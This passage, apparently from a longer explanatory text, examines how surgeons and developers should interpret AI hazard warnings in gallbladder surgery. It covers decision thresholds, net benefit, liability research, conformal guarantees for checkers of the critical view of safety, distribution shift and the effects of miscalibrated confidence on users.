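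Suppose the surgeon pauses, moves the gallbladder aside and looks from another angle. If a worrying view is five times as common when the hazard is present as when it is absent, seeing one raises the odds of a hazard to 90 to 199, a probability of 31%, and conversion becomes reasonable. If a reassuring view is five times as common when the hazard is absent, seeing one lowers the probability to 1.8%, just under the threshold for a pause, and the surgeon can carry on.

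The 8.3% already includes the base rate, so a surgeon who lowers it because injuries are rare counts that rarity twice.

A surgeon can also count the same evidence twice. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the two sources err independently, so that one is no more likely to be wrong when the other is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI mainly summarises the same X-ray the doctor has already read, its flag adds almost nothing, and someone who treated the two flags as independent could believe the probability was 83% when it was close to 6.5%.

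In keyhole surgery, the surgeon and the software usually rely on the same camera image, so a fold of fat that makes the main bile duct look like the cystic duct can mislead them both. Counting the same evidence twice is most dangerous when it makes a hazard seem less likely. Suppose a surgeon puts the chance of a hazard at 5% and the system gives no warning. If the missing warning were independent evidence, its likelihood ratio would be 0.10/0.95, and the probability would fall to about 0.6%, too low to justify a pause. If the system has only read the same image in the same way, the probability is still about 5% and the surgeon should pause.

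*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found this error in an experiment with 227 radiologists. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their average performance. Their performance improved when the AI was very confident and worsened when it was uncertain.

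The radiologists' answers best fitted a model in which they gave the AI too little weight and wrongly treated its output as independent of their own reading of the same image. According to the researchers' analysis, underweighting alone would still have left some benefit, but ignoring the shared evidence can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the diagnoses. The radiologists read old cases at a workstation, so the experiment does not show how surgeons would combine the evidence during an operation.

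Amin and colleagues' model suggests that better software may not solve the problem. They define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the human already has, and they argue that it stays roughly constant as an AI improves, unless the AI gets new kinds of data. With moderate overlap, a weak AI worsens the decisions of a person who double counts the shared information, while a strong enough one improves them. With high overlap, in the model, it is always better to leave the decision to either the human or the AI alone. A surgeon cannot hand the operation to an advisory program, so the practical answer is to look for evidence the software lacks, such as a scan from before the operation, the feel of the tissue or a dye X-ray of the bile ducts.

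### When a pause does not settle the matter

A pause is attractive partly because it leaves the other choices open. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes two probability thresholds for such choices. Below the lower one, the doctor withholds treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without further tests, and in between, the doctor tests first. During an operation, the equivalents are to carry on, to change the plan, and to stop and check. A warning at 8% justifies a check, and the result may then justify carrying on or changing the plan.

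Thinking in steps also exposes a weakness in the worked numbers. If a pause prevented as much harm as a conversion and caused only a tenth as much, no surgeon should ever convert. Conversion is sometimes justified because a pause may not reveal the mistake, especially if a visual illusion caused it and the surgeon looks again from the same position.

If a pause prevented only half of the injuries, its threshold would rise from 2% to 4%, and the 8% warning would still justify it. If it prevented only one in ten, the threshold would be 20%, and the 8% warning would no longer justify pausing. Vickers and colleagues similarly argue that the less effective a drug is, the higher the risk has to be before the drug is worth giving. So the value of a warning depends heavily on what the surgeon does during the pause.

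Pausing does more harm at some points in an operation than at others. Before the first clip, it may take only a minute of everyone's time. While an artery is bleeding, stopping to check the anatomy could harm the patient. If C, the harm from pausing, rose to 20 at such a moment, the threshold would be 29%. Surgeons can't be expected to work this out while operating, so someone has to calculate the thresholds in advance and build them into the alert.

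### Comparing alert cut-offs

Decision-curve analysis compares possible cut-offs by their net benefit, which Vickers and colleagues define as

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

Here w is the odds at the action threshold, which is 1/49 for the pause and 10/49 for conversion. The formula counts each true warning in full and subtracts w for each false one. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives w from the definition of the threshold, the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected value.

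The middle row below describes the system from the earlier example. The other rows show what might happen if its developers lowered or raised the score needed for an alert. All counts and net benefits are per 20,000 checks.

| Alert cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | True warnings | False warnings | Net benefit, pause | Net benefit, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 80% | 98 | 3,980 | 17 | −714 |
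| Middle | 90% | 95% | 90 | 995 | 70 | −113 |
| High | 70% | 99% | 70 | 199 | 66 | 29 |

A net benefit of 70 is equivalent to catching 70 hazards with no false warnings. The net benefit is 0 if the surgeon ignores the system and −306 if the surgeon pauses at every check.

For a pause, the middle cut-off is slightly better than the high one. The low cut-off catches eight more hazards than the middle one but adds 2,985 false warnings, so only about one in 370 of the extra warnings is true. The low cut-off's overall PPV is 2.4%, still above the 2% threshold, so a developer who checked only the PPV would miss the problem. For conversion, only the high cut-off is better than ignoring the system. The calculation assumes that surgeons respond to the last false warning as they did to the first, which is unlikely if there are hundreds of them.

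A decision curve repeats this calculation over the range of thresholds that reasonable clinicians might choose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the United Kingdom. Machine-learning predictions of death in hospital had a higher net benefit than an established risk score, EuroSCORE II, but the investigators judged the clinical effect modest. The AUCs were about 0.83 for machine learning and 0.82 for EuroSCORE II. Predicting the outcome of a whole operation is a different task from warning of a hazard during one.

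Net benefit also penalises poor calibration, which the AUC does not measure. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk is told 4% and decides against a biopsy. Similarly, a surgical warning that should show 8% but shows 0.8% falls below the threshold, so the surgeon does not pause.

### Whose costs count

Anyone who sets an alert cut-off judges the relative size of B and C, whether they mean to or not. The patient would suffer the injury, but also spends the extra minutes of a pause under anaesthetic. The surgeon is interrupted, the hospital pays for the operating room, and the next patient waits. If a surgeon with a full list weighs the burden of a pause at 5 rather than 1, the threshold rises to 9.3%, and the 8% warning no longer seems to justify pausing.

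Vickers and colleagues expect the threshold for acting to vary with the patient's wishes. A man with young children may want a biopsy at a lower risk than an older man would. The surgeon cannot consult a patient under anaesthetic, so has to ask beforehand or rely on what most patients would want. Leivaditis and colleagues stress that a probability is not a recommendation. They warn that a value judgement is harder to contest when it is hidden in an algorithm's cut-off.

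Nobody can state these values exactly, but a rough bound is often enough. At a PPV of 8.3%, there are 11 false warnings for each true one, so a pause is justified if B is more than about 11 times C. Most patients would probably accept 11 needless one-minute pauses to avoid a major bile duct injury. Whether avoiding one injury is worth 11 needless conversions is much less obvious. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, sets out seven cost ratios in advance, which give thresholds from 10% to 91%.

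### Liability for overriding or following a warning

A surgeon may also worry about being sued, a risk the patient does not share. If this fear increased the weight the surgeon gave to a missed hazard, raising B from 49 to 111, the threshold for conversion would fall to just below 8.3%. The surgeon would then convert on a warning that, judged by the patient's interests, justifies only a pause.

Malpractice law requires a surgeon to act as a reasonably competent colleague would. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, note that there is little formal precedent for AI. A surgeon who follows flawed advice can be negligent if a prudent surgeon would have recognised the flaw, and courts have been reluctant to let doctors shift the blame to a tool. Hashimoto and colleagues also ask whether a surgeon could be negligent for ignoring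 a recommendation that may have been better than their own judgement.

Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke (2025) argue in *The AI-enhanced surgeon* that if AI tools show clear benefits for surgical patients, their use will probably become part of the legal standard of care. They also argue that surgeons need not understand how a model reaches its output, provided they know that it works as promised. For a confidence score, that knowledge should include evidence that the score is calibrated.

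The surgeon is not necessarily the only one responsible. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a developer can be liable for failing to warn of known limitations, and a hospital for using an unreliable system or failing to maintain it. In a US survey that Leivaditis and colleagues cite, 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of physicians held the clinician responsible for an error made with AI. Physicians were more likely than the public to blame the vendor (43.8% versus 32.9%).

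In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen suggested that the law might discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law tends to protect doctors who follow standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would react. It asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient after an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts they appoint.

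The US participants in the repeat rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard chemotherapy dose, they rated accepting the advice 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, they rated the two choices about the same (5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting). The 248 German physicians also rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31).

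A warning that the CVS is incomplete resembles standard advice, because guidelines already recommend establishing that view. A surgeon who overrode the warning and then cut the wrong duct would be in the position these participants generally judged least reasonable. However, the experiments used a single cancer case with no time pressure, and real trials are more complicated.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. When both the radiologist and the AI missed a brain bleed, half of the jurors sided with the plaintiff, but only a third did when told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A surgeon defending a decision to override the warning in the example would likewise want the jury to know that eleven out of twelve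 such warnings are false.

In a follow-up experiment, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% after two reviews, although the error was the same. Jurors might also be less likely to fault a surgeon who pauses and looks again. These experiments did not vary the AI's stated confidence in the individual case, so they cannot show how much harder it would be to defend overriding a 95% warning than an 8% one.

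Leivaditis and colleagues recommend recording the reason whenever a clinical decision differs materially from an AI's recommendation. A surgeon who paused at an 8% warning, checked the anatomy from another angle and carried on could record the reason in one sentence in the operation note.

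## Warnings with a guaranteed error rate

A developer who chooses an alert cut-off by its net benefit relies on sensitivity and specificity measured in a sample, and both may be lower in use. With conformal prediction, the developer instead states an acceptable error rate and uses held-out cases to find the cut-off that keeps to it. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the technique as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The model's scores need not be probabilities, so the method works with or without temperature scaling.

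### From held-out cases to a threshold

The most dangerous mistake for the CVS checker of Xiang and colleagues is a false confirmation, in which it confirms a view that experts judged insufficient. Suppose a developer will accept this in at most 10% of insufficient cases and has 19 held-out videos that experts judged insufficient. Calibration then takes three steps:

1. Score each video. For the CVS checker, this is the highest level that the product of the three criterion probabilities held for three seconds during the 90 seconds before the clip.
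2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of videos and α is the error limit. Here that is 20 × 0.9, or the 18th score.
3. Confirm a new case only if its score is higher than that.

If the new case is also insufficient, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places: below all 19 scores, between two neighbours, or above them all. Two of those places are above the 18th score, so the chance of a false confirmation is 2/20, or 10%.

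This reasoning holds for any score, even a useless one. A program that gave random scores would stay within the 10% limit, but it would also confirm only about 10% of the sufficient views. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) likewise note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the output depends on the quality of the score.

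When a question has several possible answers, such as which step an operation has reached, the standard method gives a set of answers instead of one. With 500 calibration images and a 10% error limit, the set contains the right answer between 90% and 90.2% of the time. A set of three steps would show that the model could not distinguish between them.

The guarantee assumes that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new camera or a hospital that treats more inflamed gallbladders can break this assumption. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on models that interpret medical images and text, cites evidence that when clinical data shift, conformal guarantees are weaker than they appear.

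### What the guarantee averages over

The 10% limit is an average over patients. A system could falsely confirm 3% of insufficient views in three-quarters of patients and 31% in the rest, and still meet the limit. If the second group were the patients with inflamed gallbladders, a surgeon operating on one of them would be wrong to rely on the 10%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that in general no method can guarantee the rate for each individual case. However, a developer can set limits for groups chosen in advance.

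The 10% is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A different 19 videos would give a different threshold, and a hospital gets only one. With 19 videos, there is a 42% chance that the true rate is above 10% and an 8% chance that it is above 20%. With 495 videos, the true rate would be within about three percentage points of 10% in 95% of calibrations.

*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a way to control the error rate with high probability instead. The developer chooses a limit, such as 10%, and an assurance, such as 90%. For each candidate threshold, a statistical test calculates how likely so few errors would be in the calibration set if the true rate were 10%. The threshold passes if that probability is 10% or less. In at least 90% of calibration sets, the chosen threshold keeps the true rate within the limit.

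Even a threshold that makes no errors in the calibration set needs a minimum number of cases to pass. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 10.9% for 21 cases and 9.8% for 22, so the minimum for a 10% limit is 22. By the same calculation, Xiang and colleagues put the minimum at 45 cases for a 5% limit and 230 for a 1% limit. A single error among the calibration cases raises the minimum for the 10% limit from 22 to 38.

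### Forecasting instrument movement

Conformal methods can also put a range around a numerical prediction. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues, 2025) applies them to forecasts of where an instrument will move next during the removal of pituitary tumours. The model takes 64 video frames and predicts the direction and length of the movement over the next eight, with an error in direction of 47°.

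The researchers measured the errors in held-out sequences, found the margin that contained 70% of them, and added it on both sides of each new forecast. For direction, this gave a range 112° wide. In a second version, a network learned to widen or narrow the range for each case, which reduced the width to 104°.

A forecast is most useful if it is right about both direction and length. If each range misses 30% of the time, at least one could miss up to 60% of the time. In the experiment, the movement fell within both ranges only 44% to 46% of the time. Halving the miss rate allowed for each range brought this back to between 68% and 70%, but widened the range of directions to about 212°, which is too vague to steer by.

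The researchers also had little data, with six patients for calibration and four for evaluation, whom they reshuffled 20 times. With the simpler method, coverage for length had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across shuffles. Sequences from one patient resemble each other, so six patients provide much less independent evidence than the number of sequences suggests, although Sangalli and colleagues consider the cases exchangeable because they chose the calibration data at random. *Anatomy Might Be All You Need* (2025) describes a similar forecasting model that treats all instruments as identical and follows only one, so a warning based on it could not distinguish scissors from a suction tube.

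### The panels behind the labels

A conformal limit on false confirmations defines errors by expert labels, but experts disagree about the CVS. Raters in the SAGES CVS Challenge often disagreed, even though they had to pass an entrance exam that required 75% agreement with expert ratings, and only 27 of 67 candidates passed. The three raters for each 90-second clip also rated their own confidence from 0 to 1. Alapatt and colleagues report average confidence of 0.64 for the 700 training videos and 0.58 for the 300 test videos.

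The organisers excluded operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because the anatomy was unsafe, and they required a clear view throughout the 90 seconds. A guarantee calibrated on these videos therefore does not cover some of the operations in which a warning might matter most.

The challenge's "calibration error" was a Brier score, not an expected calibration error. To set the target for each frame, the organisers moved each rater's verdict towards 0.5 according to the rater's confidence, then averaged the three. If two raters say yes and one says no, all with a confidence of 0.6, the verdicts become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the target is 0.6. The best program scored 0.022, compared with 0.124 for an earlier method. The typical gap between output and target was about 15 percentage points for the best program and about 35 for the earlier method.

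This is a large gain, but the output is still not the probability that the CVS is sufficient. When all three raters say yes with a confidence of 0.6, the target is 0.8, so a displayed 80% could mean that experts would all say yes without being entirely sure.

Good recognition did not ensure good calibration. The correlation between the teams' rankings for recognition and calibration was 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order, and the team that recognised the criteria best came ninth in calibration. To measure robustness, the organisers scored each program's recognition on subsets of the test videos, such as those from one country or one camera maker, and used its second-worst result. Robustness rankings correlated much more closely with recognition rankings (0.96). The highest recognition score was 69 out of 100 on all test videos and 59 on the stricter robustness measure.

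Alapatt and colleagues see the best programs as approaching expert level. They compare the programs with a hypothetical expert who always sides with the minority when the panel splits. This expert judged all three criteria correctly in 57% of frames, while the top five programs averaged 76%. But the hypothetical expert is wrong by design whenever the panel splits, so that score is easy to beat.

### Why errors gather in disputed videos

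Xiang and colleagues used the raters' individual votes to examine what an average limit hides. They call a video labelled insufficient "disputed" if one of its three raters thought the CVS was sufficient, and "clear" if none did.

Whether a video is disputed depends partly on who rated it. Suppose 8 of the 20 experts would approve the view in a particular video. If three of the 20 are drawn at random, there is a 19% chance that none of them approves, a 46% chance that one does and a 34% chance that two or three do. About a third of possible panels would therefore label the video sufficient, and the rest insufficient.

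A program trained on such votes learns to estimate how many experts would approve. It should therefore give this video a higher score than one that only one expert in 20 would approve, even if both are labeled "insufficient". A rule that limits false confirmations to an average of 10% confirms the tenth of insufficient videos with the highest scores, many of which are disputed. In the training data, the standard conformal rule falsely confirmed 9.9% of all insufficient videos, but 20.7% of the disputed ones and 5.8% of the clear ones.

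A better program can falsely confirm more disputed videos if the overall limit on false confirmations stays the same. Disputed videos are 27% of the insufficient training videos. If the program halves its false confirmations of clear videos from 6% to 3% and the overall rate stays at 10%, the rate for disputed videos must rise from 21% to 29%. Xiang and colleagues prove that, in their model of how panels vote, a program that predicted exactly how many experts would approve would falsely confirm more disputed videos than any other program with the same overall rate.

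The evidence that accuracy has this effect in practice is weaker. Across 11 versions of the program, accuracy correlated with false confirmation of disputed videos at 0.89, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. In the final test, the less accurate of two versions confirmed 12 disputed videos and the more accurate one confirmed 8.

Some experts would agree with these confirmations, so it is also debatable how many are mistakes. Xiang and colleagues estimate that, for programs about as accurate as their own, 56% of the disputed videos that the standard rule confirms would also fail a majority vote of the whole expert pool. The estimate depends on their model, because three votes per video are too few to determine it. Part of the excess may therefore reflect disagreement among surgeons rather than a misreading of the anatomy.

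### Certified confirmation on 300 test videos

As a remedy, Xiang and colleagues propose certified confirmation, which applies the *Learn then Test* approach to several groups at once. The same threshold has to pass for all insufficient videos, for the disputed ones and for six groups defined by equipment maker or country. It also has to limit premature confirmations, which come before the raters could see a sufficient view. If any group is smaller than the minimum sample, no threshold can pass and the program never confirms. Another dataset of gallbladder operations, Endoscapes2023, had only 20 disputed cases in its development set, too few for even a 10% limit.

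A threshold passes on the 135 disputed videos in the SAGES training set only if it gives at most 8 false confirmations, a rate of 5.9%. The gap between 5.9% and 10% allows for the chance that the calibration videos were unusually easy. The threshold then applies to every new patient, and nobody in the operating room needs to know whether a panel would have disagreed about the view.

Xiang and colleagues fixed the thresholds and the main analyses before they downloaded the test labels, and they ran the test once.

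| Result on the test videos | Standard rule | Certified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Clear insufficient videos falsely confirmed | 17 of 199 | 5 of 199 |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Confirmations that were correct | 29 of 54 | 8 of 15 |

The certified rule made fewer false confirmations, but with only 39 disputed videos the rates are uncertain. The true rate could be from 9% to 37% for the standard rule and as high as 15% for the certified rule, so the test does not show that the certified rule met its 10% limit. The test videos also differed from the training videos. The share of insufficient videos that were disputed fell from 27% to 16%, which suggests that the two sets were not fully exchangeable.

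As a compromise, developers could set a conformal limit that holds for each group on average, without the extra assurance. In the test, this rule also falsely confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos and confirmed 11 of the 62 sufficient ones on time. But when the researchers repeatedly redrew the calibration set from the training videos, the rule broke at least one of the limits 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the certified rule.

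About half of the confirmations were wrong under either rule. The certified rule limits the share of insufficient views that the program confirms, not the share of confirmations that are false. Of the 300 test videos, 238 were insufficient, so confirming 3% of them produced 7 false confirmations, compared with 8 correct ones. Xiang and colleagues also tried to guarantee that no more than 30% of confirmations would be false, but could not do so at any threshold.

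The proportion of correct confirmations could be lower in practice. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a study of 169 operations in Sichuan, China, found that surgeons reached the CVS in 18% of cases without inflammation and 10% of those with it, excluding operations in which they went straight to a fallback procedure. If the certified rule performed as it did in the test, only about a third of its confirmations in the inflamed cases would be correct.

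No surgeon has used the system, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim that it is clinically useful in its current form. All three list Xiangshu MedTech, a company in Hangzhou, among their affiliations, and they declare no competing interests.

### What "please verify" tells a surgeon

With the certified rule, the program would have prompted the surgeon to verify the view in 285 of the 300 test videos. This prompt is a form of abstention, but the same message appears both when the program cannot assess the view and when the view plainly fails a criterion.

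The warning also adds very little information. Before any output, the chance that a test video is insufficient is 79%. After "please verify" it is 81%, and after a confirmation it is still 47%. A surgeon who would check the anatomy at 47% should check it in all three situations, so the output does not change the right decision. It could still help a surgeon who wrongly believes that the view is complete, but a printed reminder before every first clip might do the same.

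Naming the missing criterion would be more useful than only asking the surgeon to verify. In the Sichuan study, 85 of 105 surgeons understood the basic concept of the CVS, but only five knew all three criteria without error, so a bare request would leave many of them unsure what to look for. Xiang and colleagues tested such guidance and found it weak. For each criterion, the program flagged 43% to 57% of the cases in which it was missing and gave false alerts in 6% to 9% of the cases in which it was met. It named every missing criterion in only 15% of disputed videos.

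Withholding a prediction can also change what clinicians decide. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested the common assumption that clinicians told an AI has withheld its prediction will decide as they would have without the AI. Withholding doubtful predictions partly reduced the harm from inaccurate ones, but clinicians then missed more patients who needed treatment than they did with no AI. Withholding impaired the decisions of clinicians who were new to AI but not of those with experience of it. These were treatment decisions, and a surgeon looking at live anatomy may respond differently. Still, a developer cannot assume that a "please verify" message has no effect on the surgeon's own judgement.

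A system may also abstain in the wrong cases. *OmniMed-Jev* cites studies in which models rarely abstained where it mattered clinically, and one in which abstention was harmful for under-represented conditions even though the overall calibration error looked small. Similarly, a surgical AI could flag ordinary but smoky views for verification, yet confirm an unusual duct of a kind absent from its training data.

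A program that never confirmed anything would meet any limit on false confirmations, so the share of sufficient views it confirms matters too. In the training data, the certified rule confirmed 28% of sufficient videos on time with a 20% limit, 11% with a 10% limit and 9% with a 5% limit. Xiang and colleagues consider even a 10% limit lax for a check before clipping. If a surgeon sees "please verify" in 95 of every 100 operations and still has to inspect the anatomy in the other five, the program saves no work, and the surgeon may soon stop reading the message.

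A program that separates sufficient from disputed videos more clearly could confirm more of the sufficient ones under the same limit. Xiang and colleagues estimate that an ideal program could confirm about 66% of sufficient test videos, although the votes alone are compatible with anything from 39% to 81%. Their program scored 57 out of 100 for recognition on the training videos, while the best challenge entry scored 69 on the test set.

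## How calibration fails and what wrong scores do to users

Temperatures, alert cut-offs and conformal limits are all set from past cases, and they hold only while new cases resemble those. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build a model and the cases it is later applied to. New cameras can cause such a shift as soon as a hospital starts using them.

### What changes in the operating room

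A network calculates its logits from pixel colours, so a camera with warmer colours could push every logit the same way. If it added 1 to each logit for "criterion met", a stated 50% would become 73% and a stated 90% would become 96%, although the anatomy is the same. The cases would stay in the same order, so the AUC would not change, and a hospital that checked only discrimination would find nothing wrong. Temperature scaling cannot undo such a shift. A new hospital may also have different instruments, techniques and patients, and then there may be no single correction that fits.

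When smoke or blood obscures the image, a well-calibrated system would move its probability towards the base rate. Networks do not do this automatically, and *Beyond Uncertainty* found confident errors in poor-quality surgical images. Much of the smoke comes from the heated instruments that surgeons use to cut and seal tissue, so the score may be least reliable during dissection. Yet if smoke affects 5% of frames, and the system gives 90% confidence in those frames but is right in only half of them, they add only 0.02 to the ECE.

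Rare anatomy has even less effect on the average. If one patient in 200 has a particular stray duct, a training set of 700 operations contains three or four examples, too few for a network to learn to recognise the duct or to lower its confidence score when one is present. The system could give a wrong answer with 95% confidence in every such patient, and the ECE would rise by less than 0.005.

A changed base rate distorts the score even if the images look the same as before. When hazardous and safe cases each keep their usual appearance and only their proportions change, the correction is

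corrected odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose developers calibrated a warning on data in which the hazard was present in 20% of checks, but at a new hospital it is present in only 5%. The base-rate odds fall from 1/4 to 1/19, so the stated odds should be multiplied by 0.21, which turns a stated 60% into 24%. If surgeons switch the software on only for difficult operations, the hazard is more common than it was in the calibration data, and the stated probabilities are too low.

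Software updates can change the scale of the scores. A new version might rank cases exactly as the old one did but produce logits 1.5 times as large. A case that used to score 90% would then score 96%. If the alert cut-off stayed at 90%, the system would also start to alert on cases that used to score between 81% and 90%. Surgeons would see more warnings, with higher percentages, even though the program was no better at finding hazards.

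Warnings can also alter the outcomes that developers later use to check them. Suppose a system warns of a 20% risk of injury in each of 100 operations, and 20 of the patients would have been injured without a warning. The surgeons take more care and prevent 15 of the injuries. The records then show only five injuries, and the score looks four times too high. A developer who lowered it to 5% would weaken the warnings that had prevented the injuries. It is safer to have experts judge from the video whether the hazard was present when the warning appeared, without seeing the system's output, which might sway them.

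### Temperature scaling at a new hospital

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether a temperature fitted on one hospital system's images still works on another's. They trained two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to recognise a collapsed lung and fluid around the lung, using 191,027 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They fitted a temperature for each network and condition on 202 other CheXpert images, then applied the networks and temperatures unchanged to at least 1,700 images from another collection, MIMIC-CXR.

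Discrimination fell from AUCs of between 0.91 and 0.94 on the CheXpert images to between 0.81 and 0.86 on the new ones. The table shows calibration on the new images before and after temperature scaling.

| Network and condition | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Average confidence when wrong, before | Average confidence when wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, collapsed lung | 0.805 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 83.3% | 86.4% |
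| ResNet, fluid | 0.746 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, collapsed lung | 0.820 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| DenseNet, fluid | 0.764 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 70.2% | 74.1% |

The changes in ECE were small, went in both directions and could all be due to chance. Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings.

That rise is expected because all four temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. At a temperature of 0.75, for example, 80% becomes 86%. The temperatures were below 1 because the networks had been underconfident on the 202 CheXpert images. If the networks had been overconfident on those images, the temperatures would have been above 1 and confidence in wrong predictions would have fallen. The Brier score is more informative than the rise itself. It did not improve in any setting, so the extra confidence brought no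 benefit to offset the harm.

The temperatures are also based on very little data. At the 3.5% base rate that Zhang and colleagues give for CheXpert, only about seven of the 202 images would have shown a collapsed lung. Labelling may explain part of the gap between the two collections. The researchers counted findings labelled "uncertain" as present in training but left them out of the test, so the networks learned to predict a slightly different event from the one they were tested on.

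A low ECE at a new hospital can be a coincidence. ResNet's ECE for a collapsed lung was lower on the new MIMIC-CXR images (0.022) than on the CheXpert images (0.080). Zhang and colleagues think the condition's higher base rate in MIMIC-CXR, 5.9%, happened to offset the network's underconfidence. The small sample may also have inflated the CheXpert figure, since the ECE includes chance gaps between predicted and observed rates.

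Zhang and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of each X-ray had influenced DenseNet's confident predictions of a collapsed lung. The influence was concentrated in the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 correct predictions and in all eight false alarms. They suggest that many collapsed lungs in CheXpert followed the insertion of a catheter on the right side, so the network had learned a location instead of the disease, though they call this evidence only suggestive. A surgical network could similarly learn where the cystic duct usually appears in the frame, and be confidently wrong when an assistant holds the camera at another angle.

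Confidence scores can be less reliable for simple cases if the training data included few of them. X-rays showing no disease other than the target mostly had a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than those showing several others, because most of the positive training cases had other diseases too. A program trained mainly on inflamed gallbladders might likewise give unreliable scores for an easy, uninflamed one.

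The arithmetic of temperature scaling is the same for surgical video, so a developer who fits a temperature below 1 at one hospital will raise confidence in the wrong answers at the next. The size of the effect may be quite different, though. Zhang and colleagues tested one pair of collections, two conditions and one repair, all on still images taken in standard positions. A surgical camera moves, its view fills with smoke and clears again, and the program may smooth its scores over time. The robustness scores in the SAGES CVS Challenge suggest that shift matters in surgical video too, but they measured recognition, not calibration.

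### What miscalibrated scores do to people's decisions

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how people respond to wrong confidence scores. It reports two experiments, each with 126 participants who were recruited online and were not clinicians. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer.

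The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, slightly more often than people working alone (65.1%). Only its stated confidence differed, averaging 60% in one group (underconfident), 70% in another (well calibrated) and 80% in the third (overconfident). Each group had 42 people, who did 10 practice tasks, answered questions about their trust in the AI and then did 30 more tasks.

In the first experiment, participants received no feedback on their answers, and most did not notice when the score was wrong. Only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one described it correctly. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, but people shown the overconfident score adopted the AI's answer 69.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the calibrated score and 40.5% for the underconfident one.

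In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice tasks whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned after each practice task whether their answer was right, and at the end of the practice they learned the AI's overall accuracy. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described its calibration correctly. The published rates let us calculate how many answers an average participant changed from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, in the 30 main tasks.

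| Average stated confidence | Told about calibration | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 |

Overconfident scores led participants to abandon right answers, and underconfident scores left them with wrong answers that the AI could have corrected. Participants still did better with a miscalibrated AI than with no AI, but they lost a large part of the benefit, nearly half of it when the scores were underconfident.

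Telling people that the AI was overconfident stopped its bad advice from making their answers worse, but they also ignored more of its good advice, and their accuracy barely changed. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before. Trust also fell, from 5.0 to 4.4, among people who learned that the AI was underconfident. They adopted its answers only slightly more often, although they should have relied on it more.

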